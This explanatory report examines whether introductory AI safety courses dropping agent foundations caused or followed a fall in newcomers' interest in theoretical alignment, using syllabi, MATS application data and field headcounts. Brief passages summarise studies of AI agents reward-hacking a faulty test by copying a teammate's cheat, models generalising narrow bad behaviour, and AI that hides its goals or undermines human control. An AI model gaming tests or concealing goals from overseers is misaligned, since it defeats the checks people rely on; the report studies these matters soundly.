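# Did dropping theory from AI safety courses cause newcomers' interest in theoretical alignment to fall, or follow it?

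## Theoretical alignment, the ways into the field, and what the causal question asks

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Around 2021, people who entered the field through its main introductory course spent some of their time on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. By 2024 the course had dropped the subject, and most newcomers (people in roughly their first two years of trying to enter alignment research) were doing experiments on language models. Newcomers may have stopped wanting to do the theory because they stopped hearing about it. But the course designers may have been following a change of interest that had already happened, or some outside development may have influenced both groups.

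The alignment problem comes from the way developers build modern AI. Instead of writing out the system's behaviour line by line, they choose a score, supply data, and let a training procedure adjust billions of numbers until the score is good. Many different internal procedures can earn the same good score but behave differently in situations the training did not cover. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a basic alignment failure in which a model does well on its training objective but acts unsafely elsewhere. Researchers disagree about what "alignment" should cover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates reliability at assigned tasks, good effects on society, and the avoidance of a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. The phrase "AI alignment" first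 appeared around 2016 in work on takeover, and agent foundations grew out of the same worry. An AI system with goals of its own would have a reason to hide them until nobody could interfere. Part of this worry is already practical, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge for safety testing.

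### Experiments and theorems

Empirical alignment is research that trains, tests or inspects existing AI models. For example, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, though one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time. Other empirical studies change the model first, then observe the effects. Betley and colleagues, whose work Nature Asia summarised in 2026, trained language models to behave badly at one narrow task and found that they also behaved badly on unrelated ones.

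Theoretical alignment is research that mainly produces definitions, theorems or conceptual arguments. One branch, agent foundations, seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, reasoning and decision. It began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2024) describes itself as a nonprofit that spent most of its history on the technical problem of building very capable AI without catastrophe and now tries to inform policymakers and the public.

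*Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), explains one of the central puzzles with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, watching the screen and pressing the buttons. Because he is outside the game, he can model all of it and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and her own decision is part of what she has to reason about. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. It describes a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it could not itself be part of any environment it considers, and there was no comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

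The gap shows up even in a choice that nobody should get wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To value the five, it would ordinarily compute the probability of each outcome given that it takes the five:

P(outcome | take 5) = P(outcome and take 5) / P(take 5) = 0 / 0

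The problem gets worse if the agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. Such an agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the 10. One statement of this form, S, is "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

1. If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five.
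2. S would then be true. The agent does get 5 for taking the five, and the half about the ten holds automatically, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

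So S has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant did not have to run a model to find that this apparently sensible definition of choosing fails.

Most work in agent foundations is like this. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems. Altair finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment, because the powerful agents the work is about do not exist yet and current models do not show the phenomenon. A commenter on the essay objected that one needs experiments to learn whether a piece of mathematics describes anything, and that a theory of agency can be tested on humans and current models. Another reader cited Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments as ideas that came from thinking first. The first commenter replied that such ideas succeeded only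 because scientists then tested them experimentally. A newcomer who agrees with the first commenter has a reason to prefer empirical work whatever the syllabus contains.

Agent foundations is only one part of theoretical alignment. Another is learning theory, the study of how the details of training determine what a neural network does with inputs it wasn't trained on. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment needs this knowledge because most current methods work by shaping the training data. Research on heuristic arguments, set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), aims for a formal account of reasoning that falls short of proof but still gives sensible estimates, mainly for use on neural networks. As part of this research, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate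 a simple random network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs, and prove that in wide enough networks this takes less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. Theoretical alignment also includes proofs about debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge who could not settle the question alone. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed rules under which an honest debater can win without far more computation than its opponent, provided the argument does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

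Theoretical work overlaps with empirical work. Wu and colleagues also measured their method's error on actual networks, and many learning theorists run experiments, so the definition classifies a project by its main product. Under this definition, a course can drop agent foundations and still teach some theoretical alignment, for instance through a week on debate.

### Ways into the field

Until about 2020 there was no standard way into the field. Newcomers were usually advised to read the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts on alignment, and to write to researchers. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners had little help working out which ones mattered or what background they assumed. Researchers could explain the basics to only so many people, and newcomers bold enough to ask had an advantage. This route probably also introduced readers to agent foundations early,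 because MIRI had focused on that subject since 2013, when the field was small.

Today the usual sequence is an introductory course, a fellowship, a grant and a job, although people skip steps or take them in another order. The most relevant course here is AGI Safety Fundamentals, which grew out of Cambridge reading groups. In its early form it took about five hours a week for eight weeks, divided between set readings and group discussion. BlueDot Impact, which came to run it, offers free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and its *About us* puts the number of people trained at more than 10,000. Its *Technical AI Safety* calls the organisation's courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". This is BlueDot's own description, but the number of people it has trained makes it plausible.

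A fellowship is a funded research placement lasting a few months under a mentor. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a ten-week programme that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS provides a $19,200 stipend, housing and $24,000 of computing. Applicants choose one or more broad tracks, then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda, and the mentors rank the applicants they want. One of the tracks is theory, which MATS says aims for "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models". Its streams include agent foundations and the heuristic-arguments work of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and colleagues work.

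After a fellowship, a newcomer often needs a grant until they find a job at an AI company, a government institute, a university or a nonprofit. The course affects which topics a newcomer has heard of. A fellowship requires a mentor in the subject, a grant requires a funder willing to wait for results, and a job requires an employer who wants theoretical work. A decline in theory could start at any of these stages, but a syllabus change would directly affect only the course.

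### Four ways the two changes could be connected

The claim that the course change caused interest to fall means that more newcomers would have wanted to do theory if the course had kept agent foundations. Whether dropping the subject was a good decision is a separate question.

Suppose a school drops Latin from its compulsory timetable, and ten years later hardly any of its pupils apply to study classics. The cut may have caused the decline, because pupils who never studied Latin couldn't find out that they liked it. Or pupils may already have been giving up Latin as soon as the rules let them, and the head teacher closed a class that was half empty. Universities may also have stopped asking for Latin, and the head and the pupils each responded to that independently. Or a few pupils may have left, which led the school to cut Latin hours, so that fewer of the next year's pupils encountered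 it, and so on until the school had no Latin teacher.

The same possibilities apply to alignment courses:

- Courses drove interest. The curricular omission (the removal of a subject from an introductory course, or its demotion to optional reading) left newcomers unaware of agent foundations, or gave them the impression that it did not matter.
- Interest drove courses. Designers noticed that participants cared less for the theory and gave the time to what participants wanted.
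- A common cause drove both. Progress in language models, say, or shorter timelines (estimates of how many years remain before AI matches or exceeds human experts) persuaded designers and newcomers separately that experiments were the better use of their time.
- A feedback loop joined them. Lower interest led to less teaching, which lowered interest further, whatever began it.

These patterns predict different results if the subject is restored. If cutting Latin caused the decline in classicists, restoring it should bring some back. If universities no longer want Latin, restoring it would mostly add reluctant pupils. If the cut and the decline reinforced each other, restoring Latin would help, though perhaps only if it lasted until there were teachers again. More than one pattern can also hold at once. The AI safety syllabus might account for a tenth of a decline in interest in theory and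 language models for the rest, so the question is partly how much each contributed.

### What exactly fell

"Interest" can mean stated interest or participation. Stated interest is what newcomers say they want to work on, for example the tracks they tick on an application. Participation is what they end up working on, which also depends on places, mentors and money. Likewise, in the Latin case, twenty pupils may sign up for a class that the school cannot staff.

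MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its summer 2026 cohort, gives figures for stated interest in theory that are easy to mistake for participation. Of 2,203 applicants, 687 (31%) ticked Theory and 1,683 (76%) ticked Empirical. Applicants could tick several tracks, and since the two figures add up to 2,370, at least 167 people ticked both. MATS made 126 offers, 36 of them to people who had ticked Theory. At least 17 of those 36 had also ticked Empirical, and the table does not give the stream in which each person received a place, so it does not show how many joined a theory stream. The ticks also tend to overstate interest in theoretical alignment, because ticking a box takes little effort and the Theory track also covers subjects such as AI welfare.

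The share of newcomers who want to do theory can also fall while their number rises. Suppose that 10 of 50 newcomers want to do theory in one year, and 30 of 600 do a few years later. The number has tripled, but the share has dropped from 20% to 5%. This can happen without anyone losing interest. If the later group includes 50 people much like the original ones, and 10 of them want to do theory, then only 20 of the other 550 do, or under 4%. An explanation of the drop would then have to cover who the new arrivals are and why they came. A syllabus cannot have changed the minds of people who had settled on language models before they enrolled.

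Growth on this scale is realistic. BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 people trained in 2024, although the later figure also includes governance and biosecurity. If intake grows almost ninefold, the number of newcomers drawn to theory has to grow as much to keep the same share. Whether the number or the share matters depends on the concern. A research group in agent foundations needs a certain number of capable recruits, so 30 are better than 10 even if they are a smaller share of newcomers. Someone who worries that the field is putting too much of its effort into experiments will look at the share.

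## What the main introductory courses taught, 2021 to 2026

AGI Safety Fundamentals never spent much time on agent foundations. Between late 2021 and early 2023 the subject went from half of one week to an optional session, and by March 2024 the course no longer covered it.

| Version | Place of agent foundations | Core reading on it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Half of week 6, with interpretability | About 40 minutes |
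| Late 2022 | A third of week 7, with governance and careers | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Early 2023 | Alternative to the default governance session | About 100 minutes, or none |
| March, June and October 2024 | None | None |
| BlueDot's Technical AI Safety, 2026 | Not among the listed topics | Probably none |

### From half a week to a third of one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. In the version he posted in late 2021, for a course starting the following January, week 6 covered two attempts to change the way people do AI research. One was interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside neural networks. The other was MIRI's agenda, for which participants read Nate Soares's defence of MIRI's approach and the survey of open problems by Demski and Garrabrant. Ngo later put these readings at 25 and 15 minutes, which add up to the 40 minutes in the table. The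 course was still small, with about 150 participants in its most recent cohort.

By late 2022 Ngo had reorganised the end of the course. Interpretability had week 6 to itself. Agent foundations had moved to week 7, which had previously covered only AI governance and now included career advice as well. Soares's piece had become optional. The core reading was a 15-minute introduction by Demski and Garrabrant, plus one of three short posts:

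- Logical induction is an idealised procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- Finite factored sets are part of an attempt by Garrabrant to replace the standard mathematical account of causation.
- Causal influence diagrams are a way to formalise the incentives of agents that learn from rewards.

Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, gave a time for almost every core reading. Adding up weeks 1 to 7, with a 10-minute post in the last week, gives:

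75 + 90 + 100 + 70 + 110 + 95 + 105 = 645 minutes

Agent foundations took 25 of these minutes, or 3.9%. Anyone who chose the 15-minute post spent 30 of 650 minutes on the subject, or 4.6%. The true share was slightly lower, because week 4 also included a full research paper that Ngo gave no time for. For people who also took the optional introduction to machine learning, the share was between 3% and 4%. Interpretability took 95 minutes, and governance and debate took 50 each.

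Participants also met for 90 minutes a week. If a group divided the week 7 discussion equally among the three topics, agent foundations took up about an hour of the roughly 21 hours of core reading and discussion. That was too little time to learn to do the research, but a participant could learn that the subject existed, get some idea of whether they liked it, and gather that the course's designer thought it worth including. Later participants could not have lost much more than this.

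For those who did like it, Ngo listed about two hours of optional articles and a textbook on causation. For the final project, he suggested a set of exercises on fixed points, the mathematics behind results such as Löb's theorem.

### The optional session of early 2023

BlueDot Impact ran the next version. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023), by a facilitator who first took the course in 2021, lists two sets of material for week 7. The default was about 80 minutes on governance, and the alternative was about 100 minutes on agent foundations. The agent foundations material covered AIXI and logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding what every copy of its own reasoning will do. It also included articles on side effects and cooperation that are only loosely related to the topic. In the archived course, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, agent foundations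 is a separate unit after governance.

After agent foundations became optional, cohorts that chose it had three or four times as much material on it as participants had in 2022, and this material made up about 15% of everything on the facilitator's list. Other cohorts had none. If about a third of cohorts chose it, the average participant had at least as much reading on the subject as a year earlier.

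The facilitator's own cohort chose theory, although the facilitator preferred governance. So at least some newcomers still wanted to study theory in early 2023, and they weren't just following the facilitator's preference. But a cohort was only a handful of people, and a technically minded group might have picked almost any technical subject over governance. The choice also came late in the course, when many people had stopped attending. Jones (2024), a member of BlueDot's staff, estimated in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 44% of participants in the early 2023 round attended the last taught session.

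### The removal

BlueDot did not run the alignment course again until March 2024 (BlueDot Impact, 2024), so there was no intermediate version with even less on agent foundations. The course's designers had a year of AI developments to respond to at once, which makes it hard to link the removal of agent foundations to any one of them.

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) lists seven taught sessions for March 2024, followed by four project sessions. None was on agent foundations. The taught sessions covered the near future of AI, the meaning of AI safety, training models on human or AI feedback, scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, for instance through debate), mechanistic interpretability, technical approaches to governance, and ways to contribute.

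A list of sessions could leave out an individual reading on agent foundations. But that spring a commenter on *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* by Jamie B (2024), an essay by one of BlueDot's founders, wrote that the latest version of the course had removed the topic. BlueDot Impact itself named agent foundations among the areas missing from the next round, in June 2024, and did so again in December in a nearly identical list for the October course.

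### The reasons on record

BlueDot said it left these subjects out because an eight-week part-time course cannot cover everything in a fast-moving field. It omitted empirical subjects as well as theory, including "model organisms" research, in which researchers deliberately build deceptive models to study them. It also made a fair case for studying agent foundations, calling it "in some ways" the basic science of alignment and noting that future AI systems might not resemble the neural networks that the rest of the course focused on.

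Lack of time explains why BlueDot had to leave things out, but not why agent foundations was one of them. A 25-minute introduction like the one in 2022 would have fitted into most timetables. BlueDot also found room for a new session in June 2024. It used the session for three subjects:

- adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave
- unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model
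- control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned

BlueDot gave several reasons for this choice: control had been out of place in the governance session, the topics were important for preventing catastrophes, and participants had expressed interest in robustness and unlearning. The last reason is the clearest evidence that participants' interests changed the syllabus, although it concerns an addition made after agent foundations had been dropped. Attendance at the final taught session fell slightly, to 67%, and Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, thought the extra week might be responsible. That possibility gave course designers some reason to be careful about adding subjects.

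The retrospective on the March course does not mention agent foundations. Jones reviewed about 8,400 resource ratings and the answers to an end-of-course survey. Six percent of the survey responses included a request for more technical content, and BlueDot responded by adding optional technical exercises and a few more readings about implementation. This feedback could not have caused the removal of agent foundations, because BlueDot collected it afterwards. It was also unlikely to bring the subject back, because participants could not rate material that was not in the course, and those who had never heard of agent foundations could not ask for it. If BlueDot relied on such feedback, a topic dropped for any reason would tend to stay out of the course.

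Moving the subject to optional reading might not have helped much. Jones found that optional resources rarely had more than 20 readers each, unless they had once been core readings or were mentioned in an exercise. Jones concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core readings, though the few who read the optional ones might be the most engaged participants. Even a small group of such participants could supply agent foundations with recruits.

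Ngo had expressed a more specific doubt about agent foundations before it was removed. In the 2022 syllabus, Ngo wrote that it was less closely connected to existing AI systems than the approaches in earlier weeks, and that there were "many disagreements" about its relevance to systems based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ngo kept the subject anyway and asked participants to discuss the dispute. They had to think of scientists who had found mathematics that explained something previously confusing, then consider whether such cases were a reason for optimism about agent foundations. A later designer who shared Ngo's doubt would have had a reason to drop the subject, but BlueDot did not give this reason in its posts.

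The commenter on Jamie B's essay offered two other explanations for BlueDot dropping agent foundations: shorter timelines made the research less pressing, and most people on a first course would gain little from a week of it so early on and might wonder why the course covered it. The commenter, who had run other AI safety programmes, called the removal "quite a reasonable decision" but was thinking of starting a course on conceptual alignment, partly because of it. Jamie B liked the idea of a separate course and suggested starting by interviewing three to five experts.

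The commenter was guessing at BlueDot's thinking, but the guesses suggest different causes. If shorter timelines also influenced newcomers, they would be a common cause of the removal and any fall in interest. The worry about beginners is a judgement about teaching, which a course designer could hold while believing that the research was valuable and that plenty of newcomers would eventually want to do it. In that case the removal would be very weak evidence about interest in theory, although it could still have reduced that interest later.

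Another critic thought BlueDot had built the course to send people into empirical research, particularly at AI companies. The critic pointed to BlueDot's short introduction to why alignment is difficult. Three of its five items were articles about training on human or AI feedback, and the other two were an introduction to language models and a video. BlueDot's current advertising partly fits this criticism, since it presents the technical course as preparation for competitive fellowships and for safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Preparing people for existing jobs is a sensible aim, but it means BlueDot could change the syllabus because employers wanted different skills, even if no newcomer had lost interest in theory.

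### Courses in 2025 and 2026

BlueDot now teaches the technical material in a 30-hour course called Technical AI Safety. Its advertised topics are alignment and training on human feedback, mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' abilities and weaknesses, control, and scalable oversight. A participant's account, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, describes units on the nature of the problem, safer training, interpretability and detection, limiting harm, and starting to contribute. Neither description includes agent foundations. These are only outlines, so a reading could still touch on the subject, but a full session on it is very unlikely.

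The same is true of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the outline of an eight-week reading group that met in spring 2026. Newcomers at MIT still meet some theoretical alignment, since the topics include debate and instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. The final week covers careers, current alignment agendas and the "empirical research workflow", the only way of doing research that the outline names. Agent foundations could come up among the agendas, but it has no week of its own.

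BlueDot's decisions also affect courses that it does not run. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, tells local groups that they can largely use BlueDot's curricula without permission. TAISI, a Toronto group, had already taught what it called almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum in autumn 2025. Its eight weekly topics do not include agent foundations either. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work, but it means that several courses may omit the subject because of a single decision, so these omissions are weak evidence that many course designers independently judged it unimportant.

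Agent foundations has survived in a few other places. BlueDot's online archive still includes the 2023 unit, but lists no reading time for it, as it does for almost every other unit. The commenter who was considering a new course thought the closest existing one was Key Phenomena in AI Safety, from the research organisation PIBBSS. The critic of BlueDot's emphasis on empirical work made a replacement, *Agent Foundations for Superintelligent Robust-Alignment*, but thought it would do much better if a researcher such as John Wentworth took it over and polished it. The critic also thought that BlueDot's course was still the standard recommendation and that no alternative was generally known.

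## Whether newcomers' interest in theory fell at all

It is much easier to find out what the courses taught than what newcomers wanted to do. Nobody appears to have asked successive groups of newcomers the same question about theory, so there are no figures tracking their interest over time. The evidence consists of detailed figures from one fellowship in 2026, rough headcounts of working researchers, and lists of projects that newcomers could join.

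### Applications to MATS in summer 2026

Of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, 31% ticked Theory as one of their tracks. MATS counted how many of them reached each later stage:

| Stage | All applicants | Ticked Theory | Theory share of all | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 | 31% | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 600 | 30% | 1,592 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 229 | 28% | 638 |
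| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 | 40% | 147 |
| Offered a place | 126 | 36 | 29% | 107 |

MATS used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the rest. Only applicants who passed both steps could apply to mentors' streams.

Before the mentors became involved, 33% of people who had ticked Theory reached the final stage, compared with 38% of people who had ticked Empirical. One possible reason is the scoring formula for the Empirical track, which gave machine learning and software engineering a combined weight of 28% and gave mathematics 7%. If MATS applied this formula to people who had ticked both boxes, mathematicians without engineering experience would have lost marks.

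Mentors ranked 33% of the Theory applicants who reached the final stage, compared with 23% of the Empirical applicants who did. Of all applicants, mentors ranked 11% of those who had ticked Theory and 9% of those who had ticked Empirical. But MATS then offered places to only 48% of the ranked Theory applicants, compared with 73% of the ranked Empirical ones.

People who ticked both boxes count on both sides of these comparisons, which blurs the differences. Comparing Theory applicants with the 1,516 applicants who did not tick Theory avoids this problem. Mentors ranked 114 of those 1,516 (7.5%), and 90 of the 114 (79%) received offers. Theory applicants were more likely to be ranked by a mentor, but much less likely to receive an offer once ranked. These two differences nearly cancelled out, so 5.2% of Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 5.9% of everyone else. A gap that small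 could easily be due to chance.

As a result, most people on the waiting list were interested in theory. Of the 63 ranked applicants who did not receive an offer, 39 had ticked Theory. Their mentors may have had too few places for the people they wanted, or may have ranked more candidates for each place. Either way, the drop came after these people had applied and impressed a mentor, so it doesn't show that they lacked interest.

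The final cohort may have included more people who had ticked Theory than the offers suggest. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 108 people who had accepted an offer, but MATS's *Summer 2026* announces a cohort of 120. If MATS filled the other 12 places from the waiting list, some probably went to people who had ticked Theory.

The analysis, dated 10 May 2026, has no named author or publisher. It almost certainly comes from MATS (2026), because it draws on individual application records, mentors' evaluations and a survey of former fellows, and recommends changes to the next selection round. According to its written summary, Theory applicants passed at higher rates than Empirical ones at most stages, but its table shows this at only one of the four stages. Another part mistakenly gives the number of people in the final stage as 1,059 instead of 804. Neither mistake affects the number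 of people who ticked Theory, the most important figure here.

### What a Theory tick measures

Few of the people who ticked Theory seem to have wanted to do only theory. The 2,203 applicants ticked 3,465 boxes, about 1.6 each, and 20% of the ticks were for Theory. At most 19 of the 126 offers (15%) went to people who had ticked Theory but not Empirical. The 31% figure is better understood as the share of applicants who were open to theory.

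Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 26 joined their second or third choice. The other 42 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, or one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a ranking. Someone who ranked a theory stream first could therefore have spent the summer running experiments, and vice versa.

"Theory" at MATS is also much broader than agent foundations. On its page for the autumn 2026 track, MATS describes seven streams, and only the one led by Demski is plainly agent foundations. The others cover:

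- the Alignment Research Center's mathematical explanations of neural networks
- singular learning theory, which applies geometry to the way networks learn
- provable defences and security benchmarks for AI systems
- reverse-engineering neural networks
- the moral status of AI systems
- tools to improve human reasoning and foresight

Some of these would not count as theoretical alignment, because they mainly produce software or experiments. If the summer list was similar, many of the 687 ticks may have come from people with no interest in agent foundations. Some applicants may also have first heard of the subject from MATS, whose description of the track makes it sound appealing.

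The 31% is hard to compare with earlier cohorts because each stream reviewed its own applicants before summer 2026, and MATS's analysis gives no track shares for those years. The autumn 2026 figures will not be directly comparable either, because MATS replaced the summer's five tracks with seven, adding options such as biosecurity and systems security. A change in Theory's share could therefore be due to the new choices on the form.

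### Head-counts of working researchers

Head-counts go back further, although they measure jobs and not what newcomers want. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations and research groups in technical AI safety. For each one it gives a founding year, a main subject and an estimated staff in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. Adding up the organisations that were active in each year gives these totals:

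| Year | Agent foundations | All technical AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 264 | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 18 | 522 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1.3% |

In 2021 there were 12 agent foundations researchers, ten at MIRI and two at CORAL, a small group founded in 2017. By 2023 Dovetail Research had added five and Orthogonal one, bringing the total to 18. The total fell to 8 in 2024 only because the count no longer included MIRI's ten. The list gives 2024 as the year MIRI's technical research ended.

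Agent foundations' share of the field fell from 4.5% to 1.3% by 2025. If MIRI had kept its ten researchers working on it, the share would still have fallen to 2.9%. About half of the fall therefore came from growth in the rest of the field, and the other half from the change at MIRI. Both could have happened without any newcomer losing interest in theory.

These numbers are rough. The analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". The analyst also used each organisation's latest size for every year since its founding, so Anthropic is counted as having 40 safety researchers in 2021, the year it began. The method gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30 doing such work, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. If the early totals are too high, agent foundations' share of the field started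 higher and fell further than the table shows.

The agent foundations figures have problems too. The list gives Dovetail five researchers in every year from 2022, but Alex Altair, in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, put the team at two, averaged over 2024. On that estimate, the 2023 total was probably nearer 15 than 18. The 2025 total is probably too low, because the list includes few people who work alone. It omits Demski, who still does this research, and John Wentworth. So at least some of the work once done at MIRI has continued elsewhere.

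The head-count measures theoretical alignment as a whole poorly because it assigns each organisation to a single subject. The Alignment Research Center, with four researchers, is the only organisation under "theoretical AI safety research". Including those four would make the share 6% in 2021 and 2% in 2025. But all 50 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are counted under evaluations, although the institute also has an agenda in learning theory. Because the institute opened in 2023, the head-count leaves out more theory in 2025 than in 2021, so the true fall was probably smaller.

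### Projects open to newcomers

Project lists are closer to what newcomers actually do. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, forms teams around projects that their leaders have proposed in advance. Three of the first 26 projects on its list for early 2025 fit agent foundations:

- Demski's project asked when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties such as safety.
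- Matthias Mayer's extended finite factored sets, one of the topics that Ngo's 2022 syllabus had offered.
- Johannes Mayer's aimed to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of letting a training procedure produce them.

None of the first 26 projects on AI Safety Camp's list for early 2026 fit as clearly, though some were still theoretical in the broad sense. Demski helped lead one on why AI systems might keep making absurd errors as they become more intelligent. Another aimed to formalise the argument that future AI could run on designs that current safety methods cannot inspect.

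The drop from three agent foundations projects in 2025 to none in 2026 is weak evidence that interest fell. If three such projects were distributed at random over the two lists, all three would land in the 2025 list about one time in eight. The lists also depend on a few individuals. Demski's choice of a different kind of project in 2026 accounts for one of the three lost projects. The 2023 camp does not suggest a steady decline either. According to AI Safety Camp's team reports, a team of six studying "soft optimisation", the design of AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes, ended up spending most of its time on the foundations and philosophy of agents.

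SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with research mentors, offered far more projects. Of the 137 that SPAR listed for spring 2026, about three were theoretical:

- a mathematical definition of how "agentic" a reward function is
- methods with formal guarantees for AI systems whose reward function leaves out something people care about
- a learning agent based on infrabayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, for problems in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice

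SPAR did not use "agent foundations" as a label, although the project on agentic reward functions comes close to it. The three projects are 2% of the 137. Many of the others concerned policy or biosecurity, so the three are a somewhat larger share of the technical projects.

The gap between SPAR's 2% and the 31% who ticked Theory at MATS is partly due to the programmes defining theory differently. Six more SPAR projects were labelled "AI welfare", which MATS would count as theory, but including them raises SPAR's figure only to about 7%. The two programmes also attract different people, and a project takes much more commitment than ticking a box. Still, the gap is large enough that participation in theory could stay low even while many newcomers were willing to try it.

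### Share, number and the wish to do theory

The share of newcomers working on agent foundations very probably fell between 2021 and 2026. The number of newcomers grew several times over, and neither the head-count nor the project lists show openings in agent foundations growing as fast. The share doing theoretical alignment of any kind probably fell too, but this is less certain because theory about neural networks grew over the same period.

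The number of newcomers who would consider theory has probably gone up. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the completed applications for its last five cohorts:

| Cohort | Completed applications | The 687 Theory ticks of 2026 as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 1,184 | 58% |
| Seventh | 878 | 78% |
| Eighth | 1,454 | 47% |
| Ninth | 1,296 | 53% |
| Tenth (summer 2026) | 2,210, including 7 duplicates | 31% |

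The last column shows the share of each earlier cohort's applicants that Theory would have needed to attract 687 people. For the number to have fallen since the seventh cohort, more than 78% of that cohort's applicants would have had to be willing to tick Theory, which is hard to believe when applicants now favour Empirical by more than two to one. The comparison with the eighth cohort is less decisive, because 47% is imaginable. The table doesn't go back to 2021, but the field was so much smaller then that 687 people open to theory would have been remarkable.

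The number of newcomers who go on to work on agent foundations is harder to judge. The number of paid posts fell when MIRI left, but most were for established researchers. For newcomers there are only a few projects in a few programmes, too few to show a trend.

The evidence doesn't show whether newcomers' interest in theory fell. The 31% figure is from 2026, about two years after BlueDot's course dropped agent foundations, and there is no comparable figure from before the change. Interest has fallen sharply if half of the applicants in 2021 would have ticked Theory, but it has risen if only a fifth would have. The 2026 figure shows only that some newcomers still care about theory.

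Even a proven fall in that percentage could come from a change in who applies, such as fewer applicants with doctorates in mathematics or physics. MATS's data are too incomplete to show whether this happened. The reported share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth cohorts, then dropped to 8% in the tenth. But the tenth cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, while those of the earlier cohorts add up to nearly 100%, and many of the missing applicants could have doctorates.

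MATS could probably produce a better series by counting how many people applied to theory streams in each of the five cohorts its records cover. Applying to a stream takes more effort than ticking a box. MATS would need to adjust the counts for how many theory streams it offered each time.

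## The case that course content shaped what newcomers pursued

Nobody measured newcomers' interest in theory both before and after BlueDot dropped agent foundations, so the evidence that the omission mattered is indirect. It comes from what is known about how courses influence people, and from studies that recorded what students chose after their university or school changed what they were exposed to. This evidence makes it likely that the omission turned some newcomers away from theory, but probably not a large share.

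### How a course can influence the choice

People rarely choose a subject they have never heard of. A mathematics graduate who would enjoy Löb's theorem may not know that anyone applies it to AI. One of the course's founders made a similar point about alignment as a whole, saying that without a course, even keen people who worked through forum posts alone might never come across the field's most important ideas. Likewise, a newcomer whose course left out agent foundations would have to find it unaided and might never do so.

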